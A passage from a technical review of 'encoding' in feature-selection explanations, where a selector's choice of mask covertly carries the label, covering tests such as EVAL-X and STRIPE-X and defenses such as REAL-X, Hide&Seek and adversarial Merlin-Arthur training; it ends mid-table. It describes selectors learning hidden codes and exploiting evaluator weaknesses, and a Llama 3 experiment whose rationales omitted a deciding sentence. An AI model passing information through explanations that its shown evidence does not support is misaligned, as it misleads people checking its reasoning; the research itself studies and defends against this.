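These cases have something in common, and Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn it into a definition. Let v be the set of features that the selector shows for some input, and let a be their values. There are two ways to predict the label from this. One can use only the fact that the features v have the values a, or one can also use the fact that the selector chose v. The mask encodes if the second fact makes a difference:

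P(label | features v have values a, and the selector chose v) ≠ P(label | features v have values a)

for some explanations that occur with more than zero probability. In statistical terms, the label and the selector's choice are dependent, given the visible values.

Puli and colleagues illustrate this with a selector for diagnosing pneumonia. It shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour if a common cold is likely. Suppose that 30% of patients have pneumonia, whatever their height. Among 175 cm patients whose height is shown, nearly all have it. Knowing that the selector showed height raises the probability of pneumonia from 30% to almost 100%, so the mask encodes the diagnosis.

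They also give a small artificial case in which the amount can be calculated exactly. The input is three fair coin tosses, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label matches coin a 90% of the time. Otherwise, it matches coin b 90% of the time. The selector shows coin a when c is heads and coin b when c is tails. The predictor can then be right 90% of the time from one visible coin, as often as if it saw all three.

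But suppose we know only that a is heads. Half the time a is the coin that counts, and the label is heads with probability 0.9. The other half of the time a is irrelevant, and the probability is 0.5. The average is 0.7, so the visible value supports 70% accuracy, and the other 20 points come from the choice of which coin to show. Showing c as well would remove the leak, because the visible values would then account for that choice. Accuracy would stay at 90%, but the share of coins hidden would fall from two-thirds to one-third. Because of the leak, hiding two of the three coins seems to lose no accuracy, when it should lose 20 points.

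A mask that is the same for every input can't encode, because its choice is never news. Neither can a mask chosen at random.

An encoding mask may look reasonable. Puli and colleagues imagine a set of film reviews in which "terrible" sometimes describes the film and sometimes the reviewer's day. A selector could work out from "not great" that a reviewer disliked the film, and then show "terrible" from the part about the day. Since the word and the label are both negative, a reader would probably be satisfied. But "terrible" also occurs in positive reviews by people who had a terrible day, and the selector doesn't show it there.

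Under this definition, a mask can encode the class even if the selector was not designed to signal it. For example, a selector that has never had any labels might show every lit pixel of a digit. Given a certain image of a 3, it shows pixels that form a 3. An 8 contains much the same strokes plus two arcs on the left, so if we knew only that these pixels were lit, the image could be either digit. Suppose the chances are equal. Once we know that the selector shows *all* lit pixels, we can infer that the left arcs are missing and the digit is a 3. The probability of a 3 rises from 50% to 100%, so the mask encodes the class.

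The leaked fact, that the pixels on the left are black, is true of the image, and a person looking at the mask would use it too. But the mask marks those pixels as hidden even though the prediction depends on them. To count them properly, the mask would have to show the black area where the arcs would have been, which would lower the hidden share.

An object's outline doesn't always encode. If a mask shows a complete truck in a photograph, the visible pixels probably identify the class, so the outline adds nothing, even if it would have been enough by itself. But the definition counts any difference in probability, however small, so most masks that follow the content of real images probably encode a little. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the accuracy depends on encoding.

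### Codes in text classifiers

Yu, Chang and colleagues described this problem in text models before the 2020 preprint appeared, and called it *degeneration* (*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, 2019). In their simplest example, the selector shows the first word of a text if the label is negative and the last word if it is positive. They argue that any jointly trained pair is at risk if its selector can guess the label.

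Their experiments made the selector much more capable of this. They took Lei and colleagues' system for beer reviews and gave its selector an extra input, the label that an ordinary classifier predicted from the full text. With about 10% of the words visible, accuracy rose from 82.05% to 87.10%, against 87.59% for the full text. Judged by fidelity alone, which was 99.4%, the trade-off seemed to have almost disappeared, but the share of selected words that human annotators had also marked fell from 86% to 68%. In one review that complained of cloudy beer like "swamp water", the selector showed a full stop, the word "looks", and "no" twice.

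On a harder version of the task, with about eight visible words per review, Yu and colleagues also trained a separate classifier on the words that the selector had hidden:

| Selection | Accuracy from visible words | Accuracy from hidden words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Original two-network system | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Same system, selector given the predicted label | 87.0% | 85.8% |

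Accuracy on the full text was 87.1%. If the visible words in the last row were really the evidence, removing them should have done more damage than removing random words. It did less. Those words supported nearly perfect fidelity when visible, yet the remaining text was almost as good without them, which is hard to explain unless the selection was carrying the label. (The separate classifier may itself have learned the code from the gaps in the text, but that would be leakage too.)

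The original system also lost less accuracy than random selection and left less useful information in the hidden words, as one would expect if it was picking out evidence. Joint training therefore doesn't always produce a strong code. However, Yu and colleagues also found some degenerate selections from the original system, including in a task with many more classes, where they had expected few.

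### Leakage in the 2020 pairs

The 2020 pairs were trained jointly, with masked pixels set to zero and a penalty on visible ones, so a code could develop. Tagaris and Stafylopatis did not test for leakage, and their scores are compatible with anything from slight leakage to a nearly complete code.

The number of visible pixels doesn't show whether a mask encodes the answer or reveals real evidence. By Lemma 1, the loss is lowest with one visible pixel or none, but the best runs showed between 10 and 46. Those runs evidently didn't reach the code with the fewest pixels, perhaps because they had found real evidence in the visible pixels, or perhaps because their code used more pixels than it needed. The example with the 1s and 7s suggests that many runs would fall in between, with pixels that are weak evidence in themselves and stronger evidence because of when the selector shows them.

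The lower fidelity on CIFAR-100 is also consistent with masks that encode the answer, because a pair that relies entirely on such a code can only be as accurate as its selector is at classifying whole images. The 2020 selectors were structured as autoencoders rather than classifiers, so they would probably do worse with a hundred classes than with ten. The fidelity of 92.46% may therefore reflect how well the selector could classify the photographs rather than how much evidence the 46 visible pixels contained.

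## Tests for whether the visible input supports the prediction

One can test whether a pair relies on a code by giving its masked images to an evaluator, a separate classifier that has had no chance to learn what the selector's choices mean.

Suppose a mask leaves 12 pixels of a handwritten 7 visible, and 40% of all images with the same values at those 12 positions are 7s. The visible values then support the answer 7 with a probability of 0.4. This calculation treats the positions as fixed in advance, without looking at any image. The predictor paired with the selector might correctly give 0.99 by also using the selector's choice of positions, but a fair evaluator should give 0.4.

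No dataset contains enough matching images to count, so a network has to estimate this probability.

### EVAL-X

Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X for this purpose. They train a network q to maximize the average of

log q(label | image masked by r)

where r is a fresh set of coin tosses that keeps each feature with probability 1/2. After training, q classifies images under the masks of whichever selector they want to test.

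The coin tosses don't depend on the image, so the images that receive a given mask are a fair sample of all images. Jethani and colleagues prove that the average is highest when, for every mask, q gives the true frequency of each label among images that share the same visible values. In the row code for MNIST, a lone dot in a row numbered 7 means the digit is a 7. Masks chosen by coin toss don't follow this code, so q can learn only how often each digit has a lit pixel in that place.

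On MNIST, the scores changed as follows:

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X (one visible pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

On chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and BASE-X from 74.3% to 51.7%, barely better than guessing. The changes were much smaller on the three artificial datasets with eleven features, where INVASE lost 1.8 to 4.5 points and L2X gained slightly on two. Those masks showed most of the relevant features and mainly left out the switch feature, so the visible values could still support most of the answers.

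### Masks that never come up in training

A low EVAL-X score can also mean that the evaluator was not trained on masks like the one it is scoring. EVAL-X trains on random masks that show each pixel with probability one half. For a 784-pixel image, the chance that such a mask shows 12 or fewer pixels is about 1 in 10²¹⁰. EVAL-X therefore gets no training on masks as sparse as those from the best 2020 run on MNIST, which are the ones that most need checking.

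L2X's 11.4% may be a case of this. MNIST's test set has 1,135 ones among 10,000 images, so an evaluator that called every image a 1 would score 11.35%. EVAL-X may have given the same answer to every nearly blank image. Even so, L2X's result would still suggest a code, since a single pixel holds so little evidence. With 12 or 39 visible pixels, though, it would be hard to tell whether a low score came from a code or from an unprepared evaluator.

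A badly trained evaluator can also give scores that are too high. Puli and colleagues imagine one that wrongly predicts "yes" whenever its input contains only a certain meaningless feature, and "no" whenever it contains only a different one. A selector that shows the first feature for "yes" and the second for "no" gets a perfect score. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but a selector trained against the evaluator could learn to exploit such a weakness.

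Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X on the datasets with eleven features by comparing it with separate models, one trained for each of the 2,048 possible sets of visible features. They compared AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. EVAL-X was always within 0.027 of the separate models, although on one dataset it ranked L2X and INVASE in the opposite order, with scores only 0.002 apart. But with 10,000 training examples, each possible mask comes up about five times on average in one pass through the data. Images have far too many possible masks for that, so the check provides little reassurance about them.

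The natural remedy is to vary the keep rate, for example by drawing a new rate between 1% and 100% for each training image, so that sparse masks come up regularly. The proof doesn't depend on a keep probability of 1/2. It requires that masks be chosen independently of the image and that the training distribution include the masks under test.

There is some evidence that training on masked images would help. Hooker and colleagues' ImageNet network reached 63.53% accuracy with only a random 10% of pixels visible, but only after training on such images. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) gave a CIFAR-100 classifier extra training on randomly masked images, at several masking rates. When trained at the higher rates, it stayed above 60% accuracy with half of the pixels removed. Without the extra training, it fell from 73% to 42% when only a tenth were removed. However, they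 didn't go beyond removing half, whereas the best 2020 runs hid 96% to 99%.

In a more targeted method, Puli and colleagues pair the masks a selector produced with other images, chosen without regard to the mask. The evaluator then trains on masks that have the right size and shape but are unrelated to the label. On MNIST, a mask that picks out 12 lit pixels of a 7 will often select black background when applied to a 3, so the evaluator would still rarely see 12 lit pixels in those positions during training.

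### Why retraining can reward leakage

ROAR retrains a classifier on the masked images being tested, so the masks are familiar to it. As Jethani and colleagues point out, retraining also lets the classifier learn the selector's code. With the row code, it could learn the row numbers from the one visible pixel as well as the original predictor did, and the mask would get a nearly perfect score.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) breaks the problem into parts:

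information about the class in the masked image = information in the visible values + information in the mask − correction

The information in the visible values is what they add about the class when the mask is already known. The correction is what the mask still adds about the class when the masked image is already known. If the replacement value makes every hidden pixel easy to recognize, one can recover the mask from the image, so the correction is zero and everything the mask reveals about the class counts towards the score.

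Leakage through the mask's shape can raise or lower an explanation's score, depending on which part of the image the test keeps. If the classifier is retrained on the part the mask leaves visible, leakage raises the score. Standard ROAR instead removes the top-ranked pixels, so if the shape of the removed region reveals the class, accuracy stays high and the explanation looks worse than it is.

Puli and colleagues describe FRESH as a similar test for text that deletes the selected words instead of masking them. Deletion leaves no marked gaps, so a classifier trained on the remaining text cannot use the mask as a cue. But FRESH and ROAR share another weakness, because both give a high score to a selection that leaves nothing useful behind, even if the selector used a feature that it did not include in the selection.

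In the three-coin example, coin c determines whether the label depends on coin a or coin b. The selector shows the coin that the label depends on, but not coin c. Once the shown coin is removed, the other two are useless for predicting the label. ROAR and FRESH therefore give the selector the best possible score, although 20 points of its accuracy come from leakage.

### Predicting the label from the mask alone

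A simple check, based on the formula above, is to train a new classifier to predict the label from only the ones and zeros of each image's mask. If it does much better than guessing on new images, the masks contain information about the class.

This would detect the row code, and it would be easy to run on the 2020 pairs because it needs only their masks and the labels. But a high score wouldn't prove leakage, because a mask that outlines a complete truck would also score high, even though the outline adds nothing to what the visible pixels show. Proving leakage requires showing that the mask improves the prediction beyond what the visible values support.

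A low score doesn't rule out leakage through the mask either. In the three-coin example, the mask reveals only whether c landed heads, which by itself is unrelated to the label. The mask-only classifier would be right half the time and would not detect the leakage. A near-chance score on the 2020 masks would make it unlikely that the positions alone revealed the label, but positions and values together could still do so.

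### Removing small parts of the input

Zheng and colleagues designed F-Fidelity to avoid both unfamiliar masks and ROAR's leakage. They fine-tune a trained classifier on images with up to 10% of the pixels removed at random, without using the explanation. To score an explanation, they remove a random half of the pixels it highlights, or 10% of the image's pixels if that is fewer, and average the drop in accuracy over 50 random draws.

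They tested the score by adding increasing amounts of noise to good explanations, so they knew the correct order in advance. The table gives the rank correlations for CIFAR-100, which run from −1 for exactly the right order to +1 for exactly the reverse. R-Fidelity is an earlier version without the extra training, and SmoothGrad Squared is another way to rank pixels.

| Score | Grad-CAM explanations | SmoothGrad Squared explanations |
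| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain removal | 0.81 | −0.68 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | −0.66 |
| R-Fidelity | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM, ROAR got the order almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage and possibly incomplete training. Leakage is plausible because Grad-CAM's smooth regions can follow an object's outline, which noise would break up. But plain removal also got the order mostly backwards, and it involves no retraining in which a model could learn to use the mask's shape. On text, plain removal did about as well as F-Fidelity.

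F-Fidelity can't show whether 39 pixels are enough to classify a CIFAR-10 image, because it would remove about 20 of them and leave the other thousand or so pixels in place. If neighbouring pixels contain the same evidence, accuracy would hardly fall, even with a good mask.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses classifiers with a backdoor, a planted pattern that triggers a particular answer. The test replaces the pixels that an explanation highlights with pixels from the clean original, so it leaves no blank regions. This should leave very little of the mask visible, but the test requires a planted pattern, so it can't measure how much evidence 39 ordinary pixels contain.

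### Which tests rank leaking masks lower

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for a test. A *weak detector* never gives its highest possible score to an explanation that leaks. A *strong detector* ranks every leak-free explanation above every leaking one. The coin example shows that ROAR and FRESH fail even the weak standard.

EVAL-X meets the weak standard if its estimates are exact and the score is the average log probability of the correct label. The highest score requires the visible values to support the same label probabilities as the full input. The selector's choice then can't leak the label, because it adds no information about the label beyond those values.

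This guarantee no longer helps when a mask has to be small. If the selector may show only one coin, no selector can reach the highest score. The selector that shows whichever of a and b counts leaks information, yet its score of −0.44 is the best possible with one coin. Always showing c leaks nothing and scores −0.69. EVAL-X is therefore not a strong detector of leaks. Masks that hide over 95% of an image are limited in the same way.

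Accuracy is an even worse measure. If the selector shows that coin a is heads, EVAL-X gives heads a probability of 0.7 and predicts heads, which is right 90% of the time, the same as with all three coins visible. In simulations by Puli and colleagues, several leaking explanations also matched the best possible accuracy. A large fall in accuracy, as on MNIST, still suggests a problem with the mask, but the absence of a fall doesn't show that the visible input supports the prediction.

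However, the gap between 70% confidence and 90% accuracy reveals the leak. The definition of encoding implies that an exact evaluator would have no such gap on masks that don't leak.

*Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation made for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is. For example, an explanation of why a patient probably has pneumonia might include the fever but leave out a clear X-ray, and an evaluator given only the fever would overestimate the probability of pneumonia.

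### STRIPE-X

Puli and colleagues' own test, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for leakage from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER

ENCODE-METER is the average amount of information that the selector's choice adds about the label once the visible values are known. It is zero exactly when the mask doesn't leak. Estimating it requires training another network to predict, from the visible values, whether the selector would choose this particular set of features, both with and without the label. If the label changes the prediction, the choice and the label are connected in a way that the visible values don't explain.

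For the three coins, one can calculate the scores exactly. Puli and colleagues set α to 20 in all their experiments, which gives:

| Selector shows | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin c and the coin that counts | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Always coin a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always coin c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Only the coin that counts | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |

With two equally common labels, a predictor that receives no input and gives each label a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69. A leak-free mask can't score lower, so a STRIPE-X score below −0.69 is a sign of leakage.

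Puli and colleagues tested this on images made of four patches, two coloured ones on the left and two photographs of a cat or dog on the right. The colour of the top left patch decides which animal determines the label. Higher is better for all three scores:

| Mask shows | Leaks? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The colour and the animal that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
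| Always the bottom animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that counts | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that best supports the answer | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| One of two coloured patches, as a code | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

Only STRIPE-X ranked both leak-free masks above all three leaking ones. It also detected leakage in REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' method of training a selector against random masks. REAL-X had learned to show only the animal that determines the label.

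The proof that STRIPE-X is a strong detector requires a large enough α, and how large depends on the explanations being compared. A smaller leak needs a larger α. For the coins, α = 20 guarantees a score below −0.69 only if ENCODE-METER is above about 0.018. Raising α would catch smaller leaks but also magnify errors in the estimate of ENCODE-METER. In the image test, an error of 0.002 lowered the best mask's score from −0.34 to −0.38.

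The 2020 masks would also be difficult to test this way. Puli and colleagues worked with selectors that used only a few different masks, so each mask came up often enough to study. A selector that picks 12 of 784 pixels may never choose the same set twice, which would leave the extra network almost no examples of each set.

### Explanations from a language model

Leakage can occur without a jointly trained pair. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge 10,000 artificial film reviews and select the words behind each judgment. One review was "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." In other reviews, the second sentence told the reader to swap the adjectives, so the first adjective described the film.

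On more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence. That sentence is a switch feature, like coin c, because it determined which adjective described the film. Puli and colleagues scored the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 reviews. EVAL-X was −0.497, above the −0.69 for an input with nothing visible. ENCODE-METER was 0.114, which lowered STRIPE-X to −2.78.

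The prompt required the model to include every word it looked at, but also to select "as few words as possible". The model may have omitted the second sentence to keep its selection short, much as a penalty on visible features makes a trained selector more likely to hide a switch feature. The experiment used one model and one kind of artificial review, so it can't show how common such omissions are elsewhere.

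## Training methods that block the mask from carrying the answer

The tests above examine masks after training. Several groups have tried to change the training so that a selector gains nothing by encoding the answer in the mask. If that works, the remaining accuracy comes from the visible features, and comparing it with the share of features hidden would show how large the trade-off is.

### A predictor that never trains on the selector's masks

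REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues built alongside EVAL-X, removes the predictor's opportunity to learn a code. The version that is easiest to follow trains the predictor first:

1. For each training image, toss a fair coin for every pixel and hide the pixels that come up tails. Train the predictor to classify the result, then freeze it.
2. Give the selector a whole image. It outputs a probability of showing each pixel, and a weighted coin toss for each pixel turns these into a mask.
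3. Let the frozen predictor classify the masked image, and add a penalty for each visible pixel to its classification loss.
4. Adjust only the selector to lower the total. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4 needs a gradient through the mask's random binary values. REAL-X estimates it with REBAR, which runs a smoothed copy of the mask next to the real one. REBAR applies REINFORCE only to the difference between their losses and gets the rest of the gradient from the smoothed copy, which can be differentiated directly. This makes the estimate much less noisy than REINFORCE alone.

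A predictor trained this way can't learn a convention like the row code, so the selector can lower the loss only by showing pixels whose values point to the right digit.

On MNIST, REAL-X classified 93.8% of test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network given whole images, a fidelity of 95.9%. Under EVAL-X, its accuracy was 86.7%. BASE-X uses the same optimiser and penalty but trains its predictor jointly, and its accuracy under EVAL-X was 56.9%. Most of that 30-point difference therefore probably comes from how the predictor was trained.

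REAL-X's predictor and EVAL-X learn from the same kind of random masks and estimate the same probabilities, so they would agree if both were exact. The drop from 93.8% to 86.7% therefore means that at least one of them is inaccurate on the selector's masks. It is more likely to be REAL-X's predictor, because the selector is trained against it and can learn to exploit its errors. Fidelity is 89% using the EVAL-X figure.

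Jethani and colleagues don't report the share of pixels hidden for MNIST, so we don't know how many pixels this took. The loss of accuracy is small partly because their rule was to keep accuracy within 5%, so without the hidden share, the small loss is weak evidence about the trade-off.

The chest X-ray results also omit the share of each image that was hidden. Accuracy on the masked images was at least 73.0%, against 78.0% on whole images. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 of these X-rays by whether the visible regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29.

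On the three artificial datasets with a switch feature, REAL-X always selected that feature and found 94% to 98% of all relevant features. Its accuracy was about a point lower than INVASE's on two datasets and level on the third. Blocking leakage doesn't itself require this loss, because a mask that keeps every relevant feature allows the same accuracy as the full input. A more plausible cause is that REAL-X's predictor has to handle every possible mask, while INVASE's only has to handle the masks its selector produces.

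### Showing only the evidence that agrees

REAL-X stops the selector and predictor from learning a code in which the choice of mask signals the answer. But the selector can still predict the answer and reveal only features that agree with it. REAL-X leaked the answer this way in Puli and colleagues' cat-and-dog test, where it hid the colour that determined which animal mattered.

This effect can be large in the earlier task, where each of 101 pixels matches the label 60% of the time. A selector that takes a majority vote of all 101 pixels gets the label right 98% of the time. It can then show the predictor a single pixel that agrees with the vote. The predictor has learned from random masks that a lit pixel makes the "lit" label 60% likely, so it predicts that label and is right 98% of the time. A single pixel chosen in advance would give 60% accuracy.

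REAL-X's objective rewards this choice, since a matching pixel lowers the classification loss and a mismatching one raises it. One sign of the problem is a predictor that is 98% accurate but only 60% confident. Jethani and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC, and neither would reveal this gap, because accuracy depends only on the predicted classes and AUROC only on how the classifier ranks the examples.

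### Hide&Seek and random replacement values

Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but change the values that replace hidden features. In their method, Hide&Seek, the predictor receives the usual m × x + (1 − m) × r for each feature, where m can take any value between 0 and 1 and r is copied from a randomly chosen training example. The method draws r separately for each feature and redraws it in every pass through the data. A feature counts as selected if its m is above 0.5.

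In the café example, a jointly trained pair could hide the temperature on warm days because a zero in that slot came to mean "warm". Random replacement makes that signal unreliable. If 40% of days are cold, a hidden temperature is replaced with a cold one 40% of the time. The predictor then applies the cold-day formula to a warm day, so the pair does better by showing the temperature.

Hide&Seek also raises the penalty during training. In pass t of T, the penalty weight is

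λ(t) = (t/T)² × λ_max

so it is still at a quarter of its maximum halfway through. With this schedule the method found 98% of relevant features, averaged over six artificial datasets. When the weight rose in a straight line it found 78%, and when it rose with the square root of t, which puts most of the increase at the start, only 38%. Unlike the 2020 schedule, this one follows a fixed timetable.

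Hide&Seek and REAL-X identified the switch feature in a median of 100% of examples, compared with roughly half for INVASE and L2X. When Ellinson and colleagues made the features correlated, Hide&Seek's figure stayed above 99%.

The next table covers all six datasets, each with eleven features. In Syn1 to Syn3 the same features matter for every example, and Syn4 to Syn6 add the switch feature. Each cell gives the percentage of relevant features that the method found, followed by the percentage of its selections that were irrelevant.

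| Dataset | Relevant features | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syn1 | 2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 |
| Syn2 | 4 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 |
| Syn3 | 4 | 99 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 82 / 1 |
| Syn4 | 3 or 5 | 99 / 4 | 90 / 4 | 98 / 15 |
| Syn5 | 3 or 5 | 97 / 3 | 83 / 1 | 88 / 9 |
| Syn6 | 5 | 98 / 4 | 90 / 9 | 91 / 4 |

By these numbers, Hide&Seek hid about 82% of the features on Syn1 and about 54% on Syn6. It couldn't have hidden much more without losing relevant ones.

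Training on 10,000 examples and explaining 10,000 took 5 seconds with Hide&Seek, 76 seconds with REAL-X and 79 minutes with INVASE. INVASE took longer partly because it was set to run for 10,000 passes through the data, while the other two ran for 500. It also has about 100,000 parameters, compared with about 3,000 in Hide&Seek.

Relevant features were harder to identify when the features came from real data. Ellinson and colleagues took the records of 30,000 credit card customers, in which one month's bill closely resembles the next, and generated artificial labels by the same six rules. On the three rules with a switch feature, Hide&Seek still found 87% to 96% of the relevant features, but 28% to 39% of its selections were irrelevant. On the Syn2 rule, it found 67% of the relevant features, while INVASE made no mistakes.

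Hide&Seek, INVASE and REAL-X also predicted which customers actually defaulted, with AUROCs of 0.770, 0.771 and 0.756. The first two are effectively tied, so Hide&Seek's random replacement didn't reduce accuracy compared with INVASE. The test includes no unmasked classifier and doesn't report how much of the input was hidden, so it can't show how much accuracy either method lost to masking.

A test on handwritten 3s and 8s also doesn't report how much of each image was hidden. Hide&Seek and the two unmasked classifiers it was compared with were all at least 99.1% accurate, but the penalty put little pressure on Hide&Seek's selector to hide anything. Hide&Seek divides the penalty by the number of features, and λ_max was 0.05 in this test, so showing the whole image would have added only 0.05 to the loss. Giving the correct digit a probability of 95% adds about the same amount.

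### Do perfect draws make leakage impossible?

Drawing each hidden feature separately can produce odd combinations, such as a huge bill between two tiny ones, and a predictor could learn to recognise these as signs of masking. Ellinson and colleagues therefore describe an ideal version, with binary masks, that draws the hidden features together from their distribution given the visible values. They claim this makes leakage "theoretically impossible".

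Their argument has two steps. With such draws, the predictor's input z has the same distribution as the original input x. And if z and x have the same distribution, the predictor can't tell replaced features from original ones, so it can't learn anything from the mask. Both steps fail when the selector chooses the mask by looking at the input. (The two counterexamples below are new calculations, not taken from the paper.)

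Take two independent features, X1 and X2, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the label Y equal X2. X1 has nothing to do with the label. Now let the selector show X1 whenever it happens to equal Y, hide everything else, and redraw whatever is hidden:

| X1 | X2 and Y | Visible | z1 received by the predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | X1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | X1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | nothing | random |
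| −1 | +1 | nothing | random |

The predictor receives two independent, evenly split values, so z has exactly the same distribution as x. Yet z1 equals Y in every case covered by the first two rows and in half of the others, which is 75% overall. The predictor can't tell which features are replacements, but it can still use the leaked label because matching the distribution of the inputs doesn't determine how they relate to the label.

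In this example, using the code never gives the lowest penalized loss. The loss is 0.56 + 0.5λ for the code, λ for showing X2, and 0.69 for showing nothing. The code beats showing X2 only when λ is above about 1.12, where showing nothing has a lower loss than either.

It can pay when the label depends on many features at once. Let x be ten fair bits, and let the label record whether the number of ones is odd or even. Any nine of the bits say nothing about the label, so without a code the selector has to show all ten or accept guessing. But it can also do this:

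1. If the number of ones is odd, show every one and hide every zero.
2. If the number of ones is even, show every zero and hide every one.
3. Redraw the hidden bits. They are independent of the visible ones, so a fair coin toss for each is a perfect draw from the conditional distribution.

On average, five bits are visible. When the number of ones is odd, each bit of z has a 75% chance of being a one, because half the bits were ones already and half of the rest become ones by chance. When the number is even, each bit has a 75% chance of being a zero. A predictor that checks whether z contains more ones or zeros is right about 95% of the time.

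The code's classification loss is about 0.113, so its total loss is 0.113 + 5λ. The total loss is 10λ when all ten bits are shown and 0.693 when none are. The code therefore has the lowest loss for any λ between about 0.023 and 0.116. At λ = 0.05, the losses are 0.36 for the code, 0.50 for all ten bits and 0.69 for no bits. Penalties in this range are realistic, since Ellinson and colleagues used a λ_max of 0.3 with eleven features, or 0.027 per feature.

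Here z is no longer distributed like x, because strings with mostly ones or mostly zeros turn up too often. The first step fails because its proof assumes that the set of visible features is fixed in advance. Ellinson and colleagues recognise the same problem elsewhere in their appendix. They tried replacing hidden features with knockoffs, artificial copies that can be swapped for the originals without changing the overall distribution, and they note that this guarantee no longer holds when the selector picks the features from the data.

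The implemented method also differs from the ideal one in using blended masks. An equal mix of two independent draws has half the variance of either draw, so a predictor might detect how strongly a feature was masked.

The switch-feature results still hold. On the datasets tested, random replacement prevented the leak it was meant to prevent, and training may never find a code as elaborate as the one for ten bits. Random replacement is useful because it makes leakage harder, but it does not guarantee that none will occur.

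### An adversarial selector

A different defence adds a second selector, trained to exploit any code in the mask that signals the class. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) trains three networks. A cooperative selector ("Merlin") shows features that lead the predictor ("Arthur") to the correct class, while an adversarial selector ("Morgana") shows features of the same image that lead it to the wrong one. The predictor gets no information about which selector chose the features, and it can answer "don't know".

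They illustrate this with photographs of boats and islands, all with both sea and sky. The cooperative selector could use a code, showing sea for boats and sky for islands. The adversary would then show the sky in a photograph of a boat, and the predictor would answer "island". The predictor can avoid this error only by answering "don't know" to sea or sky. The cooperative selector then has to show a piece of the boat.

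The predictor minimises

(1 − γ) × loss on the cooperative selector's features + γ × loss on the adversary's features

where "don't know" counts as a correct answer in the second term. After training, one can measure two error rates on test images. Let c be the rate at which the predictor fails to name the correct class from the cooperative selector's features, and s the rate at which it names the wrong class from the adversary's, each taken for the worse of the two classes. For two equally common classes, Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

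precision ≥ 1 − c − ks / (1 − c + ks)

Precision here is how often another image with the same visible values belongs to the same class, so it measures how well those values alone support the class, excluding any information in which values the selector chose.

If both error rates are 5% and k is 1, precision is at least 90%. The guarantee falls to 71% if k is 6, and to about 23% if k is 50. k combines two quantities. One compares the adversary's success at finding misleading features with the cooperative selector's success at finding helpful ones. A weak adversary makes k larger, which weakens the guarantee.

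The other is called asymmetric feature correlation. In the example, one class contains six pictures that each show a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The other class contains six pictures that each show one of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. Each fish and each fruit appears once in each class, so none of them is evidence for either. But if the selector shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, this code works on six of the seven pictures in each class, and the adversary can exploit it only on the seventh. The error rates look low because the misleading features are concentrated in one picture per class.

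Nobody can compute this quantity for a realistic set of photographs. Wäldchen and colleagues assume it is small, and conjecture that even where it is large, the features that exploit it would be hard for a selector to find.

An adversary prevents the one-sided evidence that REAL-X allows. In the task with 101 pixels, nearly every image has plenty of pixels of both values, so an adversary could find one, or nine, that point to the wrong label. One safe rule is for the predictor to name a label only when it sees 51 pixels of the same value, since no image has 51 of each. Accuracy is still 98% under this rule, but the mask can hide only 50 of the 101 pixels. Without an adversary, the same accuracy was possible with 99% of the pixels hidden.

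The clearest experiment uses census records with 12 features, one of which is sex. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a cooperative selector to show a single feature to a predictor, which had to accept only men, and penalised the selector for showing sex. Without an adversary, the selector showed education for men and weekly working hours for women, and the predictor continued to accept only men because the choice of feature revealed the person's sex. With an adversary, the selector went back to showing sex. When they raised the penalty further, it hid sex again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance, because the predictor could no longer rely on which feature was shown.

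(They had removed marital status and family relationship from the records, because both reveal a person's sex. An adversary can't prevent a selector from showing a feature that really is evidence.)

They also tested the bound on MNIST, using the digit pairs 2/4 and 6/9. They estimated precision by counting how many images shared a selected feature. One feature selected from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s. The bound never exceeded the measured precision and was close to it for large masks, but it was much weaker for very small masks, the kind the 2020 claim is about. One reason they give is that with few pixels the predictor tends to fail on one of the two classes.

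### Sufficient subset training

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a single network to output a classification and, for each feature, a number between 0 and 1. Features that score above 0.5 form the selection. The network classifies the full input, then classifies it again with the unselected features altered. The objective sums the ordinary classification loss on the full input, a loss for changing the answer on the second pass, and a penalty on the size of the selection.

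The method thus measures agreement between the network's two answers, whether or not they are correct. The accuracy changes in this table are for full inputs, compared with ordinary training:

| Dataset | Treatment of unselected features | Selected | Accuracy change (points) | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
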